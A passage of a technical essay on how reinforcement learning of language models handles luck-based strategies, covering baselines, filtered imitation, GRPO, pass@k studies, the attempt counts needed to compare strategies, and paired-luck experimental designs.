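Noise is a separate issue. Suppose a model picks a gamble 90% of the time and a reliable strategy 10% of the time. The gamble succeeds 20% of the time and the reliable strategy 80%, so the model's average reward is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, or a 26% success rate. With that average as the baseline, the table shows how much a single attempt changes the reliable strategy's softmax score, before multiplying by the learning rate.

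| Attempt | How often it occurs | Push without baseline | Push with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble succeeds | 18% | −0.100 | −0.074 |
| Gamble fails | 72% | 0 | +0.026 |
| Reliable strategy succeeds | 8% | +0.900 | +0.666 |
| Reliable strategy fails | 2% | 0 | −0.234 |
| Average | | +0.054 | +0.054 |

The average push is the same in both columns, but the baseline lowers its variance by about 45%. With the baseline, failed gambles, the most common kind of attempt, push slightly in the right direction instead of contributing nothing. The lower variance helps because a real training run uses a limited number of attempts.

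The argument requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer being scored. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that the average reward of a whole group does depend on it, because the average includes that answer's own reward. If the trainer does nothing else to the rewards, this only makes the expected update smaller, by one sixteenth in a group of sixteen.

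Shenfeld and colleagues tested how much failures matter by training a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on science questions. They compared GRPO, which learns from both correct and incorrect answers, with a method they call 1–0 Reinforce. This method gave correct answers a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0, so the model learned only from its own correct answers. With both methods, the model learned the new task similarly well and forgot a similar amount of older ones. This supports the view that sparse-reward training is a form of imitation. However, the experiment was about forgetting and used questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't measure what happens to strategies that rely on luck.

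### Why imitating successes can still remove a gamble

In the example with two strategies, suppose the model makes many attempts, a filter keeps only the successes, and the model learns to imitate them exactly. Of every 100 attempts, 18 are successful gambles and 8 are successes of the reliable strategy, so the gamble accounts for 18 of 26 successes, or 69%. Even without any penalty for failed gambles, the new model gambles less often than the old one, though still most of the time, because a larger fraction of the reliable strategy's attempts succeed and become training examples.

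The new model then makes fresh attempts, and the filter runs again. Successful gambles make up 0.69 × 0.2, or about 0.14, of all attempts, and successes from the reliable strategy make up 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.25. The gamble's share of successes falls to 36%, and another round lowers it to 12%.

| Rounds | Gamble, with fresh attempts each round | Success rate | Gamble, reusing the first successes |
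|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 26% | 90% |
| 1 | 69% | 38% | 69% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 69% |
| 3 | 12% | 73% | 69% |
| 4 | 3% | 78% | 69% |

The last column shows what happens when a trainer repeatedly trains the model on the first round's successes. Gambles make up 69% of those successes, so a model that copies them perfectly gambles 69% of the time, and further passes can't lower that rate. Kruszewski and colleagues explain that rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a fixed sample from the original model fits a fixed target. A larger sample from that model would only estimate the same target more precisely. To get below 69%, the trainer needs attempts from the updated model.

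Each round multiplies a strategy's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to sum to one. The odds in favour of the gamble start at 9 to 1. Since the reliable strategy succeeds four times as often, each round divides those odds by 4, to 2.25, then 0.56, then 0.14. The repeated effect of the difference in success rates eventually outweighs the gamble's initial popularity, which counts only once. A reader of success stories gets only the first round, after which the odds still favour the gamble by 2.25 to 1.

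The same applies to the example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues in which a rare good action and a common poor one produce equal numbers of recorded successes. A policy that imitates those successes chooses the good action half the time. If it then made its own attempts and imitated the successful ones, it would choose the good action 99% of the time.

REINFORCE draws fresh attempts from the updated model after each small step toward the filtered successes, rather than after a whole round. It therefore behaves like the column with fresh attempts, though more gradually. A pipeline that takes many imitation steps on each batch falls between the two columns, depending on how often it collects new attempts.

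All of this assumes that a reward of 1 marks the outcome the developer wants. If success means scoring above a high threshold on a continuous scale, filtering for successes can favour strategies whose scores vary widely.

### Whose successes the model imitates

The gamble also declines because the successes come from the model itself. Kim and Barke study what happens when the successes come from the model with hints instead. Developers sometimes give the model hints during training so that it solves more hard problems, then train it to write those answers without the hints. Unless the trainer corrects for the hints, this has the same effect as multiplying each answer's reward by how often the hinted model writes the answer, divided by how often the model would write it unaided.

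The paper's example has two correct answers. The model writes the first 1% of the time unaided and 10% with hints, and the second 4% of the time unaided and 2% with hints. Both answers deserve a reward of 1, but the training update treats them as if they earned 10 and 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a model that learns from people's successes would reinforce a strategy more strongly if those people use it more often than the model does, regardless of how well it works.

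A small simulation shows that this can lead training to the wrong answer. The model wrote sequences of four symbols, some of which earned a reward of 1 and others a reward of 0.5. A second policy, which supplied the attempts, wrote the half-reward sequences 4.3 times as often as the model did and the full-reward sequences less than half as often. The model that learned from these attempts settled on the half-reward sequences, while one that learned from its own attempts found the full-reward ones. Kim and Barke used exact averages, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the difference. They also stress that outside help can be useful when it points towards good answers the model rarely finds by itself.

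Shenfeld and colleagues compared 1–0 Reinforce with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers written by GPT-4o, a larger model. Both methods imitated only correct answers, but in 1–0 Reinforce the model had written them itself. At the same accuracy on the new task, the model that copied GPT-4o had moved further from its original behaviour and lost more of its older skills. It therefore seems too simple to treat reinforcement learning as a continuation of the imitation in pretraining. The update rule may be nearly identical, but in reinforcement learning the data come from the model itself and change as it does.

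### When the model's choices hardly affect success

Filtering works slowly when the strategies have similar success rates. Russo gives an extreme case with two slot machines that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A player who chooses between them at random succeeds 50% of the time. The better machine produces 50.5% of those successes, so a player who imitates them succeeds 50.005% of the time. Always playing the better machine would give 50.5%, so one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap.

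With repeated rounds, the player does learn to choose the better machine almost every time. Each exact round multiplies the odds of choosing it by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the player needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. The player loses very little in the meantime, since even choosing at random lowers the chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

Russo measures how much there is to learn from the successes with a quantity called action-influence. It is the standard deviation of the success rate across the model's choices, divided by the average success rate, then squared. For the two slot machines this is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. For the gamble and the reliable strategy it is (0.18/0.26)², or about 0.48.

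Russo proves that this number equals two other quantities. The first is the relative improvement from a round of exact filtering, judged by the effect of changing a single choice. In the example, the success rate rises from 26% to 38%, an increase of 48%. When a task has several steps and the model changes its choices at all of them, the improvement is at least this large. The second is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the distance between the old policy and the new one. It is calculated by squaring the change in each action's probability, dividing by the old probability, and adding up the results. In the example, both probabilities change by 0.208, which contributes 0.05 for the gamble and 0.43 for the reliable strategy, again giving 0.48.

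Most of that total comes from the reliable strategy because it was initially rare. This makes filtered imitation a cautious method. Russo shows that it solves the kind of problem addressed by trust-region methods such as TRPO and PPO. These methods look for the policy with the largest estimated improvement within some distance of the current one, because estimates based on the current model's attempts become less reliable further away. The developer sets this distance in TRPO, while the action-influence sets it automatically in filtered imitation, where the chi-squared measure heavily penalizes giving a large probability to a rare action.

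Each update multiplies a strategy's probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate. Because no strategy can succeed more than 100% of the time, its probability can grow only so much in one round. If the average is 26%, even a perfect strategy becomes only about 3.8 times as likely.

Action-influence can therefore be low even when one strategy is much better than the others. Suppose the model chooses the gamble 99.9% of the time and the reliable strategy 0.1% of the time. The reliable strategy succeeds four times as often, but action-influence is only about 0.009, and the first round raises the success rate from 20.06% to 20.24%. After five exact rounds the model would choose the two strategies about equally often, but a developer who saw only the first round's result might reasonably conclude that further training would not help.

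The identity also lets a developer check progress without collecting new attempts, by comparing the old and new models' probabilities on the successful attempts. If they hardly differ, the filtering has achieved little. But the identity holds for exact imitation of unlimited successes, and Russo leaves the effects of limited data to later work. With the two slot machines and only 100 recorded successes, the better machine's share would typically miss its true value by about five percentage points. The new policy would then appear to have moved about a hundred times as far as it should, with nearly all of that movement due to chance. A large movement is therefore poor evidence of improvement when the sample is small.

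### Lucky events along the way

In a task with several steps, a successful attempt contains lucky events as well as good decisions. Suppose a model runs a simulated shop. It orders stock, then demand turns out to be high in 30% of runs and low in the rest, and then the model sets its prices. It succeeds in 80% of high-demand runs and 10% of low-demand runs, or 31% of runs overall. Demand is therefore high in 77% of the successful runs (24 out of every 31).

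A model trained on the successful runs can copy the orders and the prices, but it can't copy the demand. When it runs the shop itself, demand is still high 30% of the time, so most of its runs may fail even though every run in its training data succeeded.

This also leaves the model poorly prepared for low demand, which makes up 70% of the situations in which it will set prices but only 23% of the examples it learned from. An imperfect imitator will probably make more mistakes in situations it has seen less often. According to Russo, these mistakes can lower the success rate by at most √(M × Δ/2) compared with perfect imitation, where Δ is the imitator's error on the successful attempts and M reflects how much more common a situation is for the imitator than in those attempts. For the shop, M is about 3.1 (70% divided by 23%), which makes this limit about 1.8 times as large as it would be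 without the mismatch.

REINFORCE avoids part of this problem because it never uses successes from an old model as a fixed target. Lemma 5.1 also holds for random demand, so each step on fresh attempts still follows the policy gradient on average. With a baseline, failures in periods of low demand also enter the update, so the pricing decisions that matter most are less scarce in the data.

In a deterministic environment, the gap disappears and M equals 1, because copying all the actions of a successful attempt reproduces the success. For example, when a sound program checks written answers, a model that exactly imitates its own correct solutions will be correct every time.

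Kruszewski and colleagues describe the target policy of such a filter, which removes all the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the same proportions as before, because a right answer always passes. With environment luck, the same filter changes the proportions in every round, because strategies that succeed more often supply more examples. It also needs several rounds where a deterministic task needs one, at least if the imitation is exact. In the example with two strategies, the success rate never rises above 80%, however many rounds are run, because even the reliable strategy sometimes fails.

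Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated filtering and imitation converges, under certain conditions, to a policy that always succeeds. If several such policies exist, it reaches the one closest to the original model. They assume that an answer always earns the same reward and that a policy with a perfect record exists. Both assumptions are reasonable for arithmetic, but neither holds for a start-up whose success depends on the market, so the theorem doesn't cover the gambles at issue here. They also acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet one of the proof's mathematical conditions.

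In tasks with luck, then, the case for filtered imitation depends on repeated rounds, and each round can only change the shares of strategies that appear among the attempts. Russo notes that the method does nothing to make the model try unfamiliar actions, and that progress could stall if the model settles too early on one way of acting. In the example where the reliable strategy has a probability of 0.1%, a batch of 100 attempts would not include it about nine times out of ten. The filter would then keep only lucky gambles, and imitating them would leave the model gambling as much as before or slightly more.

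## The view that reinforcement learning only strengthens what the pretrained model already does

Training on a model's own attempts can reward only what the model tries. If a model always funds its simulated start-ups by mortgaging the house, a thousand attempts will show how badly that works out, but not what happens when a founder asks customers to pay in advance. Some researchers think reinforcement learning of language models generally makes the pretrained model's existing approaches more or less common without adding new ones.

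If this view is right, there is a limit to how far training can correct luck-based strategies. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a poor plan that succeeds 2% of the time and a gamble that succeeds 20% of the time. A reliable plan would succeed 80% of the time, but the model never tries it. Training therefore favors the gamble, the best of the plans the model does try. If each round of training makes the model exactly imitate its own successes, it gambles 91% of the time after one round and 99% after two. Its success rate rises from 11% to almost 20%, so a developer watching the reward would think training was going well.

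### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, has the model make a group of attempts at each prompt. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The prompt then has no direct effect on the model, except through any penalty the developer adds.

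The table gives the chance that every attempt in a group fails. The figures for groups of 8 at success chances of 0.2% and above come from Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), and the others follow from the same formula.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All 8 attempts fail | All 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
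| 5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% |

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding at a task, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If it has no chance, every group fails, however long training lasts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the developers had picked a task the model couldn't do at all. The program had no bug.

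Zhou points out that training on exact average rewards would strengthen any correct approach with a probability above zero, however small. Real training uses small samples, so it can lose a rare approach before sampling it often enough to strengthen it. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, training doesn't reward any of them, but updates from easier problems change the same network and can make the rare approach even rarer.

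The problem may be harder to notice in tasks with environment luck. A gamble that succeeds 20% of the time produces at least one success in 97% of groups of 16 attempts. These groups do affect the model, but they contain no information about a reliable plan that it never tries. A developer would see that something is wrong if the reward stayed at zero, but might attribute a steady reward of 0.2 to the task being hard.

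### What happens when models get many attempts

Most of the evidence for this view comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. When k is large, pass@k also reflects approaches that a model rarely uses, so researchers can compare it before and after reinforcement learning to see whether training added new approaches.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images. Their mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. With one attempt, the trained models did better than the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning). With tens or hundreds of attempts, the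 base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage it solved of those problems and of 821 similar ones it had not trained on.

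| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A model's average pass@1 can easily rise while its average pass@256 falls if it improves on some problems and gets worse on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 72% chance of solving the second. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from about 15% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 86% to 50%.

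Several other findings suggest that training mostly reweighted existing approaches. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers on two AIME problems. These answers were about as probable as the base model's own more typical answers, though two problems are a very small sample. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found a compatible pattern inside small models, where GRPO made a few targeted changes and mostly improved the use of existing pathways.

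Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, it did clearly better than its base model at every number of attempts. So a model of this size could learn to solve more problems, but reinforcement learning on its own attempts hadn't taught it to.

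Their explanation is that language has vastly more possible sequences than Go or Atari games. Programs can learn those games by starting from random play and keep finding better strategies, but random tokens almost never form a correct solution, so training a language model depends on the pretrained model to produce sensible attempts. This dependence also limits exploration, because most attempts resemble what the model already writes, and the rest are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Training then moves the model further towards its familiar approaches.

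The paper's evidence is weaker than its summary, which says that base models consistently surpass trained ones as the number of attempts grows. In its comparison of six training methods, all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on the 821 new problems. A fairer summary may be that coverage barely changed at first and fell with longer training.

No sharp line separates the approaches a model has from those it lacks, either. Yue and colleagues note that even sampling tokens at random would produce a correct solution after enough attempts. The practical distinction is whether a strategy appears within the number of attempts a developer can run.

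### What pass@k means for luck

A high pass@k can come from luck. A gamble with a 20% success rate has a pass@16 of 97%, but a founder who mortgages their only house to take it once has an 80% chance of losing the house. People who can't repeat a decision care about pass@1, which reinforcement learning raised substantially in these experiments. Lower coverage at large k is therefore not a failure to correct luck. It matters mainly because later training can't strengthen a strategy that has disappeared from the model's attempts.

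The experiments also leave a lot of room for improvement through reweighting. On the new problems, the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 percentage points above any trained model's pass@1. The trained models were still far from reliably solving everything the base model could sometimes solve, so a lack of new approaches was not their only limitation. However, these tasks had fixed answers and no environment luck, so they don't show how well training would select between a gamble and a reliable plan.

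### Strategies that work only on some tasks

A model may also lose a reliable strategy that it does try, if the strategy works only in certain situations. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, studies a simplified model that has one set of strategies for all its tasks. Training changes each strategy's share according to

new share ∝ old share × exp(τ × f)

where f is the strategy's average success rate across all the training tasks, τ is the amount of training, and ∝ means that the shares are then rescaled to sum to one. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero.

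A model might choose between a gamble that succeeds 30% of the time on every task and a careful plan that succeeds 90% of the time on one task in ten and never on the others. Their average success rates are 30% and 9%. If the model starts out using each equally often, training raises the gamble's share to 89% by τ = 10. The overall success rate improves from 19.5% to 28%, but on the tasks that suit the careful plan it falls from 60% to 37%, because the model now gambles more often on those tasks too.

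Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on certain tasks, every gain in average success must lower success on some task. This tradeoff disappears if one strategy does at least as well as the others on every task. A reliable plan that beats a gamble on every task can therefore replace it without lowering success on any of them.

The formula assumes much of the view's conclusion, since it can only multiply the shares that strategies already have. It also assumes that the model can't choose a different strategy for each kind of task, whereas real language models can adapt to the prompt. Liu shows that if each task had its own policy and training used exact averages, no task would get worse. A language model is somewhere between these extremes, and the theory doesn't specify where any particular model falls.

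Zhou proposes a practical way to protect rare strategies. Before training on a problem, the developer samples eight answers from the base model. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. If none is, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method outperformed ordinary GRPO both on single attempts and on many attempts. However, it can't add a strategy the model lacks. With environment luck, the initial check could also be misleading, because one lucky gamble would make the problem look safe for ordinary training.

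### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some of the base models' successes at large k may not reflect useful abilities. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach a correct final answer through incorrect or incomplete reasoning. With a thousand attempts, such lucky answers could account for many solved problems. Their proposed metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its written reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct.

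They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. They had a smaller language model judge each chain of thought several times, because there were too many solutions for people to check by hand. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

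The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model could already solve most problems correctly in a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training was too narrow for that test, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked by hand the answers to the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model had solved. They found at least one correct chain of thought for five of the six clear cases, compared with four of six for the trained model. So some of the base model's rare successes come from correct reasoning, even if many of its correct answers don't. The disagreement depends on small numbers of problems, since a single AIME problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues' comparison also relies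 on one trained model and a fallible judge.

Their theorem is useful for luck because it describes how reweighting can work. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, p the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are

- correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
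- faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to reach the right answer (α > β), training makes correct reasoning more common on average, even though the grader checks only the final answer. If that condition fails, training can reinforce faulty reasoning.

In the earlier example, where the reliable strategy starts at 10% of attempts and the gamble at 90%, the same formulas give an average advantage of about 1.23 for the reliable strategy and −0.14 for the gamble. But the theorem assumes groups that contain both successes and failures and are large enough to give stable averages. If p is zero, training has no attempts at the reliable strategy to strengthen.

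### Training that reaches new problems

ProRL, a 2025 study whose title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries, challenges the view more directly. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new reasoning patterns after training but also reported some loss of capacity, measured by pass@k. It suggested that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Coverage kept falling in the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, which is evidence against that explanation, but the run covered only mathematics.

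*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a small experiment that shows more clearly how a model can get past a reward of zero. Prakash and Buvanesh gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of connections and must find the path to a given endpoint. It never solved the hard version, which has ten paths of ten points each.

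Four training methods all stayed at zero: a version of GRPO, two methods that tried to score individual steps, and one that rewarded the model for getting at least one success in several attempts. One of the step-scoring methods estimates a step's value by how often attempts succeed when the model continues from that point, so if every continuation fails, every step scores zero. The other can use a different model to make the continuations. When Prakash and Buvanesh supplied one that could solve the puzzle, about half of the steps received a nonzero score, but the model being trained still didn't learn the task.

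The model learned to solve the hard puzzles when half of its training puzzles were easier, medium-difficulty ones with five paths of five points. The training used no human solutions, and its method did not change. A model trained only on the medium puzzles reached about 65% on the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh think it learned smaller skills, such as following one path to its end and then going back to try another, which it could combine on the harder puzzles.

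The model learned habits that didn't transfer when it trained on puzzles that were too easy. After training on puzzles with only two paths, it often checked two paths and then answered, even when there were ten. When the training paths had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. Training on a mix of all the difficulty levels solved the problem, so the developer didn't have to know in advance which puzzles would help.

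This suggests that a model could learn a reliable strategy it never uses on a hard task by training on easier versions first. A model that won't try a cautious plan for running a shop for a year might try one for a week, and the habit could carry over. But the easier tasks would need to reward the same behaviour as the hard one. If the shop never had a bad week, the model might learn that it didn't need any savings. The puzzle involves no chance events, and no one seems to have tested this approach on luck-based strategies inherited from pretraining.

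Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report progress on ordinary mathematics problems. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. A teacher then supplied worked solutions to ten problems that were difficult but solvable and ten that were just out of reach. The model learned from these solutions, then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this process three times.

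Across five models and three sets of problems, the new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Models trained with the new method solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved after 256 attempts. They also failed to solve 38 problems that the base models had solved, so 350 remained unsolved.

These results support the idea that training can go beyond the base model, but the new approaches may have come from the teacher. The main comparison is between the full method and ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't separate the effect of the worked solutions from the effect of the training that followed. Some of the starting scores also look suspiciously low. The base model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, although Wen and colleagues had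 considered it capable enough to judge other models' solutions to them. If the test cut off long answers or misread their format, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to avoid those problems.

The strongest models of 2026 solve mathematics problems far harder than any in these experiments. A model that proves a new theorem has done more than repeat a proof from its training data, so these systems can clearly combine what they know in new ways. But besides reinforcement learning, their developers use larger models, better pretraining data, worked solutions, tools and many attempts at each problem. No one appears to have published a comparison that isolates the contribution of reinforcement learning, which would require the pretrained model's results on the same problems with the same number of attempts. Even from that comparison, we would learn little about luck, because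 a correct proof stays correct every time someone checks it.

### When reweighting is enough

Even if reinforcement learning never teaches a language model anything new, it could still stop the model from gambling by strengthening a better strategy the model already tries. In the earlier example, a reliable strategy that began at 10% of attempts replaced the gamble within a few rounds. A plan that appears once in 1,000 attempts is harder to strengthen, partly because the chi-squared limit on rare actions keeps each round of filtered imitation from raising the plan's probability by much.

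For everyday decisions, the pretrained model probably uses reliable strategies sometimes, since its training text also includes cautious advice. The risk that it never uses a reliable strategy seems greater when few people have written about that strategy or when it takes a long series of unusual steps.

A developer can get some idea of which case applies by sampling the pretrained model before training. A strategy that the model uses 1% of the time will appear at least once in 300 attempts with about 95% probability. If a reliable strategy appears, reinforcement learning can strengthen it. If none appears, further training on the same tasks will probably settle on the best available luck-based strategy, and the developer will need to add easier tasks or demonstrations of something better.

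## How many attempts it takes to tell a reliable strategy from a lucky one

A model that tries both a gamble and a reliable strategy still needs enough attempts to show which works better. Suppose a simulated founder who mortgages the house succeeds 50% of the time, while one who asks customers to pay in advance succeeds 60% of the time. After eight attempts with each plan, the mortgage plan will have more successes about a quarter of the time, and the two will be tied almost a fifth of the time, so sixteen attempts are often too few to show which plan is better.

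### Comparing two success rates

Statisticians plan such comparisons with a standard formula. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, each strategy needs about this many attempts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if the strategies were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time. The square brackets contain the variances of the two outcomes, which measure how much results vary from one attempt to the next. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many attempts.

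| Success rates | Attempts with each strategy | Total time at four hours an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 7 | 56 agent-hours |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 3,080 agent-hours |
| 49.5% and 50.5% | about 39,000 | about 310,000 agent-hours |

The formula's approximation is rough for samples as small as seven, so a careful experimenter would run a few more attempts. Some of the software tasks on which developers now train agents could realistically take four hours each. At that length, the comparison between 50% and 60% would take a single agent more than four months of continuous running.

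The formula also assumes equal numbers of attempts with each strategy. In on-policy training, the model's current policy determines how often it uses each one, and a model that inherited a luck-based strategy will mostly use that. If it uses the better strategy in only 5% of its attempts, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes almost 4,000 attempts in total instead of 770, because the few attempts with the better strategy give a poor estimate of its success rate.

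The hardest comparisons are often the least important. A model that wrongly settles on the 49.5% strategy loses an average of one success per hundred attempts. A model that settles on a gamble that succeeds 20% of the time, when an alternative succeeds 80% of the time, loses 60, but a few dozen attempts are usually enough to detect the difference, even if the model seldom tries the alternative.

### Failures too rare to see

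This reassurance doesn't apply to strategies that almost always work but occasionally end in disaster. If a strategy fails 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no failures, and a developer needs about 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even a strategy that fails 17% of the time would succeed 16 times in a row about one time in twenty.

Suppose a trading strategy earns 1 unit in 99% of attempts and loses 200 units in the rest. It loses about 1 unit per attempt on average, yet most groups of eight attempts would contain only profits. Telling it apart from a strategy that always breaks even takes about 3,100 attempts. People who sold this kind of insurance-like bet for a few profitable years could well have written confident books about it, so a model could plausibly inherit the habit.

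Policy gradient training handles this case correctly on average if the algorithm doesn't shrink the loss from a disaster. Most groups of attempts push the model gently towards the strategy, and the rare group with a disaster pushes it strongly away. However, a short training run may include too few disasters, or none. If the reward is only 0 or 1, a ruinous failure counts the same as an ordinary one. A strategy that fails 1% of the time then looks almost as good as one that fails 0.1% of the time, and telling them apart takes more than 1,000 attempts with each.

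### Why training can settle the matter gradually

Each attempt moves the policy slightly, and these movements add up over many updates, so training doesn't have to test every pair of strategies separately. Suppose the model uses two plans equally often, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 60%, and the trainer subtracts a baseline of 55%. A success then moves the model towards the plan that produced it, and a failure moves it away by a similar amount. A single attempt moves the policy in the right direction 55% of the time. The combined movement from a group of eight attempts is in the right direction about 60% of the time, and from fifty groups, or 400 attempts, about 98% of the time.

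These figures assume that updates are small enough for the model to keep using both plans. With large updates, a lucky start for the worse plan could make the model nearly abandon the better one, and it would then take a long time to collect enough evidence to switch back.

The 400 attempts are fewer than the 770 in the formula because training only has to drift toward the better plan when one exists. It doesn't need a statistical test's protection against false positives, since choosing either of two equally good plans does no harm. But spreading the comparison over many updates doesn't create extra evidence. For success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the drift needs about 40,000 attempts to point the right way 98% of the time.

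Related tasks can supply some of the attempts needed to tell a reliable strategy from a lucky one, because every task updates the same network. A training step with eight attempts at each of 24 tasks contains 192 attempts. If every task involved the same choice, such as whether to retry a failed payment, four steps would supply 768 attempts. Together these might be enough, even though the attempts at any single task would not be.

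Pooling evidence across tasks fails when the best choice differs between them in ways the model doesn't detect. Retrying a payment may fix a temporary fault, but it may charge the customer twice if the first payment went through. If most faults in the training tasks are temporary, the model could learn to retry every time. Pooling also fails if the model treats two similar tasks as unrelated. For example, success with a simulated bakery may not change what it does with a simulated bookshop.

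Reinforcement learning can also fail to correct a lucky strategy when all the attempts share the same luck. A thousand simulated start-ups that all trade during the same boom provide little more than one observation of the economy. The model could learn from them that borrowing heavily works, and the large number of attempts would make this conclusion look much more reliable than it is.

### Giving every attempt in a group the same luck

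Exposing attempts to the same luck can also be useful for comparing them. In duplicate bridge, players at different tables receive the same cards, so a pair can't win just because it had better hands. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) applied this idea to reinforcement learning of a tool-using language model. All attempts at a prompt face the same chance events in the paired design, while each attempt gets its own in the independent design. Both designs draw new events for each new group of attempts, and any single attempt faces the same odds in either.

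The model worked in a simulated back office with thirteen tools for tasks such as looking up customers, changing orders and issuing refunds. A tool call could fail, return old information or hit a limit on how often the model could use the tool. To keep luck equal across attempts, Sakib made each chance event depend on the tool, the order or customer involved, and how many times that event had already occurred. Two attempts that made the same call therefore had the same fault, even if one made it earlier than the other.

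The benefit depends on the luck share, which is the fraction of the variance in reward explained by the environment's chance events. To estimate it, Sakib ran the model on 16 tasks, eight times under each of eight sets of chance events. Differences between the sets' average rewards reflect environment luck. Differences within a set come from the model's own sampling and from how its choices interact with the chance events, so they don't measure skill alone.

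Under tool faults, the luck share rose from between 0.33 and 0.38 before training to between 0.44 and 0.53 after. This is probably because the model made fewer mistakes of its own, so chance events explained more of the remaining variation. If so, luck becomes a larger obstacle to learning as a model improves.

If E is the variance from environment luck and P is the remaining variance, the difference between two attempts' rewards has a variance of 2(E + P) in the independent design and 2P in the paired design, so pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − λ, where λ is the luck share. For the same precision, the independent design would need about 1.5 times as many comparisons as the paired design at a luck share of 0.35, and twice as many at 0.5. In the example with success rates of 50% and 60%, pairing at a luck share of 0.35 would reduce the attempts needed with each plan from 385 to about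 250, if luck affected both plans equally and every pair of attempts met new events.

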